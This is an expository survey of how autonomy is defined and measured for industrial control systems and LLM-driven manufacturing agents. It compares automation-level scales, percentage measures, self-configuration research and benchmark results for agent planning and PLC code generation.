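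Moniz (2013), in *Robots and humans as co-workers*, applies a similar distinction to factories, quoting a 2011 Defense Department document. An automatic system follows a path somebody gave it and corrects small deviations, while an autonomous system directs itself towards a goal. Moniz says an autonomous system can choose its behaviour "to reach a human-directed goal". Holding the tank at 50% all day is a path. If the goal were instead to keep the boiler supplied, a system that worked out when to fill the tank would be choosing its own path.

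However, control systems in ordinary plants already set some intermediate aims. The tank's level controller, for example, calculates an inflow target that no person entered and passes it to a flow controller. Few engineers would call two linked PID loops autonomous for that reason. The reply excludes them only if autonomy requires a choice between different kinds of intermediate aim, such as filling early, starting a second pump or asking the boiler to draw less. Müller and colleagues don't say how much choice is enough.

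It is also unclear which goals are final. Supplying the boiler is a final goal for the tank but an instrumental one for a company that wants steam to make paper. If engineers instead told the system to deliver steam by any permitted means, supplying the boiler would become one of its instrumental goals. This kind of autonomy is therefore a matter of degree, because how much a system decides for itself depends on how much people have specified.

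Even on this reply, industrial systems do not set their own goals. They are free only to choose how to pursue the goals people give them, and premise 1 was supposed to settle whether that freedom counts as autonomy.

### Autonomous from whom, and over what?

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, argued that autonomy is a relation. He separated executive autonomy, which concerns how an agent pursues a goal, from motivational autonomy, which concerns the goals themselves. In these terms, the strict argument is against motivational autonomy, and Müller and colleagues defend executive autonomy.

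Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) developed the idea further in *Founding Autonomy*, arguing that for a particular goal and a resource it needs, an agent is either autonomous from particular others or dependent on them. An AI that moves the tank's setpoint between 30% and 70% without approval is autonomous from the shift operator within that range. It is not autonomous from the engineer who set the range or the owner who wanted the boiler supplied, and it depends on the level sensor for every decision. If it runs on a vendor's server, it also depends on the vendor.

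Castelfranchi and Falcone add that joining an organisation limits an agent's autonomy but can also increase it by giving the agent powers and resources. Connecting the tank's AI to the boiler's production schedule might do both. The AI could fill the tank ahead of demand without asking anyone, but the scheduling software could overrule it.

In *Governance & Autonomy*, Gharib, Lollini and colleagues (2020) turn a relational view of autonomy into a design method for networks of cyber-physical systems. They assign autonomy separately for each activity. A component has full autonomy if it can perceive its surroundings by itself and carry out the activity safely, partial autonomy if it needs information from others, and limited autonomy if it cannot carry out the activity safely. Governance rules then determine who may monitor, warn or control the component.

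In their worked example, a car overtakes on a two-lane road, and the component whose autonomy varies is the human driver. With a clear view, the driver has full autonomy. In fog, roadside equipment supplies the missing information, and the car's assistance system may issue warnings. If the system classifies the manoeuvre as unsafe, it may brake or stop the driver from changing lanes. The example is only hypothetical, but it helps correct the assumption that people always hold the autonomy and lend some of it to machines.

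Despite his conclusion, Lodwich also accepts that whether a system counts as autonomous can depend on a person's relation to it. He observes that a highly automated weapon is "automatic" to the soldier who commands it but "autonomous" to the enemy, who cannot command it.

Under the relational reply, the label "autonomous" is uninformative until the speaker says from whom, over what and within which limits. For example, the tank is autonomous from the staff of the factory next door, who have no access to its controls, but this is unimportant. Once those details are given, several statements about autonomy are true, including the strict argument's conclusion that these systems are not autonomous from their owners with respect to their final goals.

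### The employee with a target

A production manager whose company tells her to ship 400 tonnes by Friday did not choose the target, but she decides the order of the batches, who works on them and when to stop for cleaning. Most people would say she has a good deal of autonomy at work. If she can be autonomous while working towards a goal that others set, then a machine should also be able to.

She took the job for her own reasons, which weakens the comparison. She can dispute the target, refuse an unsafe order or resign. Shipping 400 tonnes is an instrumental goal for her, and earning a living may be closer to a final one. The tank's AI has no goal beyond supplying the boiler.

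A conscripted medic is a better comparison. He never agreed to serve and cannot resign, but he has wide discretion over whom to treat first and how. Discretion over means therefore doesn't require consent or a private purpose, and a machine could have it. But the medic can also object to an order and answer for his decisions afterwards, so the reply establishes only part of what people mean by autonomy at work.

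### Critics of the either/or

Bradshaw and colleagues, like the Defense Science Board, think systems should not be divided into autonomous and not autonomous. The two views are not independent, because Bradshaw and colleagues were responding to the Board's report, which cites work by one of them, David Woods.

The Board defined autonomy as a capability that makes an action automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. Any capability that people delegate to a machine counts as autonomy under this definition. Designers set the limits of a machine's independence, because it can act only with the information, computing time and algorithms it has. The Board concluded that no machine or soldier is fully autonomous, and told the department to consider how well people and machines perform together. It also complained that the armed forces underused proven functions such as automated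 take-off and landing.

The Board's best-known statement is that "all autonomous systems are supervised by human operators at some level". Moniz extends this to manufacturing but rightly adds that the meaning of "supervision" needs closer analysis. If designing limits into the software counts as supervision, the statement is true of every machine, and we can't learn from it who is in the control room. The statement can be false if supervision means watching a running system with the power to stop it, since a warehouse robot may run unwatched until it requests help. The Board's evidence is stronger for the claim that people always configure these systems than for the claim that people always supervise them.

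Bradshaw and colleagues go further and call "autonomous system" a misnomer. SAE uses the same word because machines don't govern themselves, whereas Bradshaw and colleagues use it because no machine or person can perform competently in every task and situation. They note that a thermostat does its one job well until it goes out of calibration, and that a home thermostat would be useless outdoors in Antarctica. They make the same point about a Navy SEAL, who seems highly autonomous but depends heavily on his team. They are right to warn against leaving out the operating conditions, but their objection to the term is too strict, since few people who call a system autonomous mean that it can do everything.

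Bradshaw and colleagues propose asking how much the machine can handle and how much people let it do. They call it under-reliance when people let a machine do less than it can. NASA's early Mars rovers, for example, could do more by themselves than their controllers allowed. A large team of engineers directed them closely because failure would have been so expensive. Over-trust is the opposite, giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. If an AI controls the tank well but may only make recommendations, that would be under-reliance. Letting it move the valve when nobody has tested it with a stuck sensor would be over-trust. People can make both judgements without deciding whether the AI is "really" autonomous.

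The other myths that Bradshaw and colleagues (2013) attack mostly concern the belief that autonomy removes people. They argue that a more autonomous machine changes human work to setting goals, monitoring and redirecting, and does not always reduce the number of workers. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) repeats the point about monitoring. The Board found that it was "not uncommon" for 170 people to support one combat air patrol by unmanned aircraft. These cases are mostly military, though, and Bradshaw and colleagues accept that minimising human involvement can make sense for some jobs in industrial manufacturing. Their argument also relied on machines having narrow abilities at the time, an assumption that language models have since weakened.

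### What depends on the word

Responsibility is the most serious matter. Bradshaw and colleagues maintain that only people decide what to delegate and are held responsible for outcomes. Calling a system autonomous can obscure this, because an inquiry may stop at "the system decided". Suppose the tank's AI raises the level to 68% before a peak, and the water reaches a corroded fitting and floods a pump room. The AI chose 68%, but somebody allowed it to go up to 70%, and somebody was responsible for the fitting. Investigators who follow the strict argument would look to these people. They would still have to decide how to divide the blame, and the engineer who set the range may not have foreseen this use of it.

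The word "autonomy" can lead people to trust a system too little or too much. The Board found that it made some military leaders imagine computers acting uncontrolled, which limited the use of systems that worked. Nicols worries that the public will credit a programmed system with its own decision-making process, which could lead people to trust it too much. A later study by the Defense Science Board treated building trust and making systems more trustworthy as separate tasks. Changing the label might build trust, but it would not make systems more trustworthy, which requires engineering and testing.

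Self-legislation hardly matters in marketing. Lodwich observes that "autonomous" suggests to customers that they will spend less time monitoring a product and fixing its problems. This is a claim about supervision and intervention, which customers can check by comparing the hours they spend on these tasks before and after installation. No vendor is offering a system that chooses its own final goals, and customers probably wouldn't buy one.

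## How is the degree of autonomy measured?

Engineers measure autonomy either with a numbered scale of levels or with a percentage. The scales measure different things, so a machine can rank low on one and high on another. Both methods date back to at least the 1960s. *Stufung und Messung der Mechanisierung und Automatisierung* (Ulrich, 1968), a German survey of ways to grade and measure automation, lists at least nine sets of levels and includes ratios for textile mills, sewing-machine factories and Soviet metalworking.

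### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

A widely cited scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978). *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* reviewed how a person and a computer could share remote control of an undersea vehicle's arms and sensors. The scale ranks levels of automation by who chooses an action and how much the person learns about it. Isaksson (2019) lists the levels in a later wording in *The Autonomous Industrial Plant*, a conference talk from the automation company ABB.

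Suppose somebody has to decide whether to raise the tank to 55% before the boiler's morning peak. At level 1, the operator decides without help. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the change within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting. It always informs the operator at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the operator.

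The tank's PID loop is at about level 8 because it moves the valve without approval and the operator can look up the valve's position on a screen. An LLM agent that works out a whole production plan but needs approval for each command is only at level 5. The scale measures how much authority people have given the computer, not how hard its job is, so it fits the broad sense of autonomy better than the narrow one.

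### Four stages instead of one ladder

Sheridan later co-wrote *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides a task into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. In this model, each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system gets four ratings instead of one.

An AI that only advises on the tank's level might be fully automatic in acquiring and analysing data, half automatic in deciding, and manual in acting. A remotely operated valve is nearly the reverse, since the operator reads the gauge, works out what to do and presses a button, and a motor moves the valve. The two systems need people with different skills, which is clear from the four separate ratings but would be mostly lost in an average.

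### SAE's levels for cars

The six-level format now common in industry comes from cars. SAE International defines levels 0 to 5 by how the driver and the system divide the task of driving. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at level 2 it does both, but the driver still watches the road and responds to what happens. At level 3 the system does all the driving, but the user must take over promptly when it issues a "request to intervene". A level 4 system can reach a safe state by itself if something goes wrong, so nobody has to be ready to take over. It can do so only within its operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for. A level 5 system does not have that restriction.

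The SAE levels describe what the user is supposed to do. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. A car can also be at level 3 in a traffic jam and at level 0 ten minutes later, after the driver switches the automated driving feature off.

A level 4 vehicle may still need human help. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless vehicle meets unannounced roadworks and reports that it cannot get past. A person elsewhere sends it a new path, and it completes the trip. It stays at level 4 because the person advised it but did not drive it. Its level would be the same whether it needed such help once a year or every hour.

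### ABB's levels for plants

ABB adapted the format for industry in 2018. Isaksson presented an extended version in 2019, which Gamer, Hoernicke and colleagues (2020) published as a journal article, *The autonomous industrial plant*. The table lists what people do at each level and follows Isaksson's slides, which mark the detailed version for plants as work in progress.

| Level | General role | In the control room | In the field and in maintenance | In planning and scheduling |
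|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Control everything | Operate all equipment by hand | Do every task | Draw up plans and schedules by hand |
| 1 | Specify setpoints | Start up, shut down and change over the plant by hand; respond to alarms | Do most tasks when the system notifies them | Request a plan from business software, adapt it and decide when to carry it out |
| 2 | Specify intent | Start up and shut down with the system's help; correct faults with decision support | Follow the system's instructions on what to do and when | Ask the system to adapt plans to the current situation |
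| 3 | Confirm proposals and act as fallback | Request start-ups and shutdowns, which then run automatically; deal with unfamiliar faults | Do the few tasks that standard operation still leaves to them | Oversee plans that the system revises when production deviates (the slide names no human task) |
| 4 | Supervise | Watch the system, and take charge in situations it does not cover | Step in only in exceptional situations | Release the schedule |
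| 5 | May be absent | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The tank with its PID controller is at level 1. At level 2, people have to ask the system for help. At level 3, the plant itself raises the alarm and proposes solutions, and people confirm them.

At level 3, the operator also "must be ready to take back control at any time" when the system requests it, according to Wiese's *How autonomous are today's industrial systems?*, another ABB article. Suppose an AI has run the tank for six weeks when the inlet pressure falls below anything in its training data, and it hands over control. The operator now has to find out the water level, how much water the boiler is drawing and how the AI was responding. Neither Isaksson's table nor Wiese's description specifies how much time the operator should have. A large tank with a slow leak and a small one feeding a big boiler could both be at level 3, though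 the operator might have an hour on the first and perhaps two minutes on the second.

Isaksson gives several reasons why the format suits plants less well than cars. A driver controls little more than speed and lane position, while a control room has dozens to hundreds of setpoints. Any driver can drive any car, but a company cannot easily move an operator to a different plant. A car has one driver, but a plant has control-room operators, field operators, process engineers and schedulers, which is why the table needs so many columns.

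The table still leaves out engineering, which Gamer and colleagues treat as a separate phase of a plant's life with its own level. For Wiese, a system at level 3 in engineering can perform every part of a configuration task itself. A plant could therefore be at level 4 in its control room while engineers still configure everything by hand.

### The schemes from ARC, NAMUR and WIB

NAMUR, an association of process-industry companies that use automation, proposed three autonomy levels in its 2016 recommendation on remote operation, NE 161. In 2020 the consultancy ARC Advisory Group published a scale from 0 to 5. Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer then reworked ARC's levels for NAMUR and its sister organisation WIB in *Achieving Autonomous Operations*, an article in the German journal atp that passed peer review in December 2024.

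The levels on ARC's scale depend mostly on which problems the automation can handle. At level 1 it supplies information to people, and at level 2 it keeps process values at their setpoints. A level 2 bottling line puts a label on every bottle, while a level 3 line also detects half-full bottles and removes them. At level 4 the system might detect that a pump is about to fail, switch to the standby pump and notify the staff, who repair the first one. ARC's example of level 5 is a mine with driverless haul trucks that avoid obstacles, including people, though evidently only the trucks are at level 5, not the whole mine.

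Litjens and colleagues pay more attention to time. At their level 4, selected process units run by themselves from one planned shutdown to the next. At level 5, all process units do, and equipment breakdowns never cause an unplanned shutdown. Level 5 therefore depends partly on how reliable the equipment is and how often the company plans to shut down. The definition sets no minimum interval between planned shutdowns, so a plant that stops every month could qualify as easily as one that runs for four years.

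The upper levels compare as follows:

| Level | SAE | ABB | ARC | WIB and NAMUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The user takes over promptly on request | Operators confirm proposals and take over on request | People stay available for problems that the programs do not cover | People intervene outside defined operating conditions |
| 4 | Nobody has to intervene within the design domain | Operators supervise | People repair the fault and put the system back into autonomous operation | People work on the units that are not yet autonomous |
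| 5 | Nobody has to intervene on any road a driver could manage | People may be absent | People may not have to intervene, and may be elsewhere | People mainly do maintenance during planned shutdowns |

A control room at level 4 on ABB's scale still needs staff, though a buyer who knows SAE's scale might expect to leave it empty. The schemes also differ at lower levels. SAE puts conventional cruise control at level 0 because it holds a speed without responding to events on the road. A PID loop does much the same for a tank, but ABB puts it at level 1 and ARC at level 2.

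The WIB and NAMUR scheme is the most practical of these because a company can use its three matrices to assess a plant. The matrices cover equipment, process and production management. Each row deals with one subject, such as alarm management or sensor robustness, and the columns list the features required for levels 3, 4 and 5 and the work needed to move up.

Litjens and colleagues work through the row on process control. The plant starts at level 2, with operators who watch conventional controllers and intervene when necessary. It reaches level 3 by adding control based on a model that predicts deviations, and level 4 with software that recognises whether the plant is starting up, running or shutting down, and responds accordingly. Level 5 requires control loops that adapt to changing conditions and a way to carry on when an important instrument fails, such as switching to a backup sensor.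 The self-tuning tank needed this ability to carry on when its level sensor stuck at 46%.

None of these steps requires machine learning, as the refineries' predictive models and the self-tuning controller show. A plant could reach level 5 in this row without AI, and another could install an LLM agent and stay at level 2 because its operators still start it up by hand.

### ABB's review after five years

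Isaksson and Gamer, in *Autonomous systems – five years on*, revisited the ABB scale and found "significant progress". A robot that places explosives in drill holes had been through two field tests in a Swedish mine. ABB's collision-avoidance system had steered a tugboat in the port of Singapore, though nobody had yet tried its docking software on a real ship. For a gas field 300 km off Norway, ABB had built a one-button start-up that saves about 5,000 operator clicks and up to 10 hours. Isaksson and Gamer say the key was automating what the supplier and the customer had learned over many years of running platforms.

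They also think some industrial uses may widely reach level 4 or 5 before cars do, because mines and process plants are fenced off and their staff have safety training. They report clicks, hours, field tests and the number of trucks converted at an Australian mine, but do not assign a level to any of the projects they describe. These figures are more informative than a level would have been, which suggests that the levels are not a good way to track progress.

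### Autonomy as a percentage

The IEC's measure looks more exact. Electropedia defines the degree of automation as the proportion of a system's functions that are automatic. A note adds that the figure is valid only for a system with specified limits, and only with weights on the functions. As a formula,

$$D = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if function $i$ is automatic and 0 if it is manual, and $w_i$ is its weight.

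A hypothetical plant has 200 operating functions, of which 190 run automatically. With equal weights, its degree of automation is 190/200, or 95%. If the system boundary is widened to include 40 engineering and maintenance functions, all of them manual, the figure falls to 190/240, or 79%, although the plant itself has not changed. A vendor reporting the first figure and a union reporting the second could both be correct, because they would be using different boundaries.

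The weights can change the score just as much. Suppose we keep the original boundary, but the ten manual operating functions include start-up and emergency response, so we count each of the ten five times as much as an ordinary function. The denominator becomes 190 + 50, and the plant again scores 79%. Electropedia's entry requires weights but gives no method for choosing them or for deciding how finely to divide the work. If an engineer lists "control the tank" as three functions (measure, calculate, move the valve) instead of one, the automatic total rises by two although nothing in the plant has changed.

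### Objections to levels

ARC itself says that different parts of a plant are likely to be at different levels. A plant with four units at level 4 and a boiler house at level 1 would average 3.4, which describes none of them, and the company would still have to staff the boiler house around the clock.

A single figure also hides the conditions. Xia tested language models on 100 events in a small automated production system, and checked whether each model gave the right control command. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, was right 81% of the time before any extra training. It got every routine event right but only 41% of the exceptions, such as missing parts and failed sensors. In a plant where 95 of every 100 events were routine, the same model would score about 97%, and it would be no better at the exceptions. (Further training on examples from the system raised it to 100% on both.)

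In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that real automation does not fit a single scale of levels. They cite a US aviation report on airlines that had written strict levels into their policies. Several airlines concluded that the linear order they had assumed did not exist, because pilots switch autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off in many combinations. Jamieson and Skraaning found the same difficulty in process plants, where protections, controllers and scripts overlap so much that assigning a level is "a speculative endeavour". When a speaker at a 2014 workshop on automated drilling asked whether anyone found levels useful, nobody said yes.

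Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that levels of automation predict how well people will perform. An earlier review of 18 experiments had found that they do, but only four used participants who were not students. In those four experiments and in Jamieson and Skraaning's own study of licensed nuclear operators, the level of automation had little consistent effect on performance or workload. The nuclear study did find a large effect on situation awareness, the operators' grasp of what the plant was doing.

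The Defense Science Board called the US military's many studies of levels of autonomy "counter-productive" because, it said, they focus too much on the computer and wrongly imply that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. According to the Board, Sheridan meant his levels as a vocabulary for describing the interaction between person and computer at a given moment, but others turned them into development roadmaps. The Board wanted designers to decide instead which functions to assign to people and which to computers in each phase of a mission.

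A higher level of autonomy is not always worth having, although some in industry also treat the levels as a roadmap. One of Isaksson's slides is headed "Increasing the level of autonomy", and Wiese says the objective is to eliminate the need for human intervention. Gamer and colleagues point out that the main purpose of self-driving cars is to replace the driver, whereas autonomy in a plant can improve yield, product quality and safety and reduce energy costs. If an advisory system at level 2 already achieves most of the energy savings, moving to level 4 may add little benefit and make the handover harder when something fails.

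### In defence of levels

Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to David Kaber, an engineering professor who defended levels of automation as convenient and as the best guidance researchers could offer designers until a replacement existed. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also thought the approach could survive, with some parts simplified and others worked out in more detail.

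Kaber's defence is weak when the levels are used to predict how operators will behave, because a convenient prediction that fails in real control rooms can do harm. It is stronger when they are used in contracts and staffing plans. A buyer who specifies level 3 for start-up tells the vendor that operators will confirm each proposal and take over on request, and tells the personnel department to keep operators on shift. This use doesn't depend on a theory of human performance, but it does require both sides to use the same scale and to attach the level to one function under stated conditions.

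SAE's standard includes a "usage specification", which combines a level of automation with a design domain, such as a level 3 feature for heavy traffic on motorways. When industry adopts the level number but omits the domain, it leaves out the more useful information.

### What a fuller measure would report

A plant's equivalent of the design domain is its operating envelope, the range of conditions and actions within which the system may run by itself. The "defined operating conditions" in Litjens and colleagues' level 3 are close to this idea. For the tank, the envelope might allow setpoints from 30% to 70% while the boiler draws 10 to 40 tonnes of water an hour.

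Their planned shutdowns are also a reason to measure how long a system runs without help. The simplest figure is the hours under AI control divided by the number of interventions. Suppose two tanks each ran for 8,000 hours last year with 16 interventions, an average of one every 500 hours, or about three weeks. The first tank's interventions were spread throughout the year, but 15 of the second tank's came within two days of a start-up. If the company sent an operator to every start-up, it could leave the second tank alone for most of the year, while the first might need someone at any time.

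This figure is easy to distort. If operators switch the AI off for a difficult week, that week isn't counted and the average improves, so the plant should also report the share of time the AI was engaged. A low number of interventions may also mean only that nobody was monitoring the system.

The last item to report is configuration, including who does it, how often and for how long. An invented report covering all the items for the second tank might read as follows. The AI moved the setpoint within its envelope without approval for 8,000 of the plant's 8,700 operating hours, or 92%. Operators intervened 16 times, 15 of them around a start-up. One operator supervised the tank along with 60 other loops. An engineer from the vendor retrained the model every three months, taking three days each time. Such a report is longer than a label like "level 4", but a manager could use it to plan shifts.

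Researchers have published parts of a measure of autonomy. Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* treats the level of automation as one design choice, alongside which function to automate and when. Cardin's *Classification of cyber-physical production systems applications* (2018) describes production systems by seven criteria, with separate ratings for what the machine can do and what people do. The machine's rating runs from C1, for connecting to sensors, through C3, for interacting with other systems, to C5, for reconfiguring itself after a disturbance. The rating for people depends on whether they make all the decisions, make most of them, follow the system's guidance or only supervise.

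In Cardin's table of 24 published applications, most of them laboratory experiments, the systems that needed people least were not the most capable, which is why the two ratings should stay separate. In eight applications, people did nothing but supervise, and all eight were at C1 or C2. Two applications reached C3, and none reached C4 or C5. People did more than supervise in both C3 applications, and they made most of the decisions in the one running in industry. The sample is small, and Cardin suggests that laboratories favour full automation partly because people are not always available for experiments.

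Xia's 2026 thesis applies the IEC ratio to production run by LLM agents, and assesses planning separately from execution. A step that needs a person stays in the plan as a manual service and lowers the degree of automation. If an agent turns an order into ten steps without help and machines carry out eight of them, planning is 100% automatic and execution is 80% automatic. Xia's ratio covers only the work of completing a task, so it leaves out the work engineers did beforehand to describe the machines and their services to the agent. Xia's criteria also don't include how long the system can run before somebody has to intervene.

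## Can AI-driven systems configure themselves?

The self-tuning tank configures itself in a small way when it changes its own gain. It cannot connect a second valve, determine what that valve is for, or set how far it may open. Researchers usually use "self-configuration" more broadly, to mean that a system sets or changes its own parameters, structure or connections without an engineer.

Adding a conveyor to a production line involves most of the steps in configuring a system. Suppose a filling machine sends boxes along a conveyor to a robot, which stacks them on pallets. The company buys a second filling machine, with its own conveyor, to feed the same robot. Before the new conveyor may carry boxes, a person or software must detect it, read its description, match its functions to the task, set its parameters, check that the enlarged line is safe, and release it for use. Software can now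 do part of each step, but it always relies on something that people supplied beforehand.

### From self-managing computers to plug-and-produce

IBM started its autonomic computing programme in 2001, when large computer networks were becoming too complicated for people to manage by hand. The name refers to the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat without conscious effort. Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM set out the programme's aims in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003). Administrators would state general policies, and computers would configure, repair, optimise and protect themselves accordingly. A new component would register itself and its capabilities, and the rest of the system would adapt to it.

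The mechanism is a loop with four stages (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) that share a store of knowledge. The self-tuning tank fits this pattern because it monitors the valve and the level, analyses the readings, plans a new gain, and executes the plan by writing that gain into the controller. The store of knowledge matters most for self-configuration. In the tank, it contains a formula and a target that an engineer chose, and in IBM's plan it contained the administrators' policies.

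Jay Lee, Behrad Bagheri and Hung-An Kao brought the idea into manufacturing with *A Cyber-Physical Systems architecture for Industry 4.0-based manufacturing systems* (2015). Their 5C design has five levels. The connection level collects data from machines, and the conversion level turns it into information, such as how worn a bearing is. The cyber level compares each machine with others like it. The cognition level presents the results so that somebody can make a decision, and the configuration level sends the decision back to the machines. Cardin's ratings from C1 to C5 follow this scheme.

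The 5C design requires less independence than "self-configure" suggests. At the cognition level, expert users receive the results, and the configuration level may only carry out their decisions. A milling machine could therefore count as configuring itself even if it slows down because a maintenance engineer read a wear forecast and chose a lower speed.

Plug-and-produce is the factory version of plugging a mouse into a computer. The computer recognises the mouse because it sends an identifier and somebody has already written a driver for it. This is harder with factory equipment, which does many different jobs and can injure people. *Plug-and-Play Sensor Evolution in Software-Defined Vehicles through Asset Administration Shells* (2026), which applies ideas from factory research to cars, cites a review by Khabbazi and colleagues that found the field's "persistent core goals" to be interoperability,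 less engineering effort and automatic configuration. Other researchers have demonstrated sensors that identify themselves to a network under IEEE 1451, a family of standards for smart sensors. Discovering a new device is therefore probably the easiest step to automate, as long as the manufacturer built an identity into the device and the device and the network share a protocol.

### A description that software can read

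To use a conveyor that has joined the network, a system also needs to know what the conveyor can do. German industry addresses this with the Asset Administration Shell, a standard machine-readable description of a piece of equipment. Ellwein, Dietrich and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Asset Administration Shell Maturity Model*, describe it as a hierarchy of "submodels", each covering one aspect of the equipment, such as its nameplate, technical data or capabilities. An industry association publishes templates for the common submodels. Each entry in a template has an identifier that points to a shared dictionary, such as ECLASS.

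The new conveyor's shell might contain the value 0.5, the unit metres per second, and an identifier that means "maximum belt speed". Software from another manufacturer can then find and use the value, even if the conveyor's manual has a different name for maximum belt speed.

The standard does not ensure that the number is correct, though. Ellwein and colleagues give the example of a five-axis milling machine whose manufacturer starts the description while still designing the machine. At first, the shell has two of the eight submodels its makers expect to need. Every required entry is present and correctly formatted, but the feed rates and spindle speeds are partly estimates, and some of them change when the manufacturer finishes designing the drives. Software that read the early version would get outdated numbers, and a format check would not detect the problem.

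Filling in these descriptions is tedious, and most older equipment has only a manual. Xia therefore tested whether language models could write the descriptions from manuals and datasheets. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, processed documents for 20 components, including sensors, actuators and controllers, and produced 2,259 elements for seven people to check. An element might be the conveyor's maximum speed, with its name, definition, unit and use. Depending on the model, 62% to 79% of the elements were usable without editing. The better models gained little from being able to look up definitions in ECLASS.

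These figures look low beside another of Xia's results, which is that most models got most individual fields right more than 95% of the time. The two are consistent, because an element passed only if all its fields were correct. With five fields, each right 95% of the time and independent of the others, the chance of a fully correct element is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

If the conveyor's description had 30 elements and the model got 79% of them right, about six would need correcting. A reviewer would still have to read all 30, because nothing marks the wrong ones.

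### Commissioning a robot cell in two hours

Liu, Xu and Polzer (2026) automated discovery and description together in *Agentic AI-enabled Semantic Commissioning of a Cognitive Digital Twin for Reconfigurable Manufacturing*. Their laboratory cell has two industrial robots, two conveyors and an overhead depth camera. When somebody rearranges the cell, an image-recognition model finds the equipment, and software fetches a 3D model of each item from a database. An agent running on GPT-5.1 extracts the specifications from PDF manuals. It then connects the digital twin to live data, subscribing to joint positions for a robot and belt speed for a conveyor.

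Liu and colleagues report that this takes two hours on average, compared with several weeks for a skilled engineer. The size of the saving is uncertain. They also put it at 95%, which implies an original time of 40 hours, or about one working week. Elsewhere, they describe a reduction "from hours to minutes". They do not describe a timed trial of an engineer doing the same job. Even saving one week would matter to a factory that changes its layout every month.

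The agents set up only the digital twin; the robots and conveyors already had working controllers. Liu and colleagues say the system can also send commands back to the equipment, for example to change a robot's feed rate, but they report no test of this.

The two hours also exclude a good deal of earlier work. People corrected the labels on 588 images used to train the model to recognize the equipment. They supplied the 3D models, the manuals, and a table listing the data that matter for each type of equipment. If the camera detects an unregistered object, the system prompts a person to identify it. Liu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

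### Matching functions to a task

Once the software has a description of every device, it has to determine which devices can do the job and in what order. One way is to use a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current state to the goal. The planner needs rules that specify what must be true before each action and what will be true afterwards. For example, a conveyor can move a box only if the box is at the conveyor's entry, and afterwards the box is at the conveyor's exit. Engineers normally write these rules by hand. *From Capability Models to Automated Planning* (2026) presents a method for generating them from the capability descriptions in an Asset Administration Shell.

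Xia instead gave the matching to language models. A user typed a task in ordinary language, and a "manager" agent broke it down into steps for the modules of a laboratory production system, such as transporting or testing a workpiece. "Operator" agents then turned each step into calls to individual devices. Across 50 tasks, 88% of the resulting sequences ran successfully and achieved what the user had asked for, which would be 44 of the 50. (In another passage, Xia applies the same figure to individual operations, which would be a weaker result for any task that needs several of them.)

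The model was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in 2022, so the score is weak evidence of what current models could do. The test conditions are more informative, because the agents did not have to find out what any machine could do. Every module already had a digital twin, and every function had a software interface with a written description. The agents had to choose functions, order them and fill in the details. Xia treats such interfaces as a prerequisite and concludes that people still have to oversee the system.

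In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026), Köhle, Anicic and colleagues at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich tested what happens when a machine does not behave as described. They simulated a small factory, with six modules around a hexagonal conveyor, that puts wooden blocks on plates, inspects them and delivers them. Agents running on Gemma 4, an open model small enough for one workstation, operated the factory in three arrangements: a coordinator directing an agent for each module, module agents messaging each other, and a single agent controlling everything. Each arrangement attempted nine challenges ten times each.

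All three handled the five simplest challenges every time. In the hardest one, a stretch of the belt failed silently, so the command to move a plate reported success but the plate didn't move. Nobody had written a procedure for this. The coordinator inferred that the path was blocked and sent the plate the other way round the hexagon in all ten runs. The module agents did so in five runs and the single agent in four.

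In another challenge, all the blocks stored in one assembly module were defective, and this time the single agent did better than the coordinator. The single agent switched to the other assembly module in all ten runs, while the coordinator switched in only two and in the rest kept sending plates back and forth until time ran out. A company would therefore want to know which faults to expect before choosing an arrangement, which is also a configuration decision.

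### Writing code that does not exist yet

Matching fails if no existing function does what the task requires. The pallet robot in our example has only served one conveyor. If a second is added, the controller needs new logic to decide which belt may deliver the next box. Engineers normally write this logic as a PLC program, often in a language called Structured Text, and language models can now write it too.

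Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, gave eight models 301 programming tasks. A PLC works in repeated scans, in which it reads its inputs, runs the program and updates its outputs. After every scan, Chen and colleagues compared each program's outputs with those of a reference program. When the models had one attempt at each task, 85% of their programs compiled into something a controller can run, but only 75% behaved correctly. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 97% and 84%.

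One of the faulty programs shows why the checks must be so frequent. GPT-4o had to write a program that shifts values along a row of four outputs, one place at a time. It put the instructions in the wrong order, so the newest value was copied into all four outputs. A reset corrected them two scans later, so a check at the end of the run would have found nothing wrong. In a sample of 157 such failures, checking only the final scan would have missed 98. On a real machine, two wrong scans might have no effect or might open a gripper.

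The typical reference program for these tasks had only 29 lines, and the success rate fell from 87% for programs of up to 20 lines to 49% for those of more than 80.

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected the generated programs to simulated equipment, which is closer to what a factory needs. In one example, a program signals a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper is slow but still within its specification, the lift goes up without the workpiece. The commands are in the right order, but the program never checks that the gripper is holding anything.

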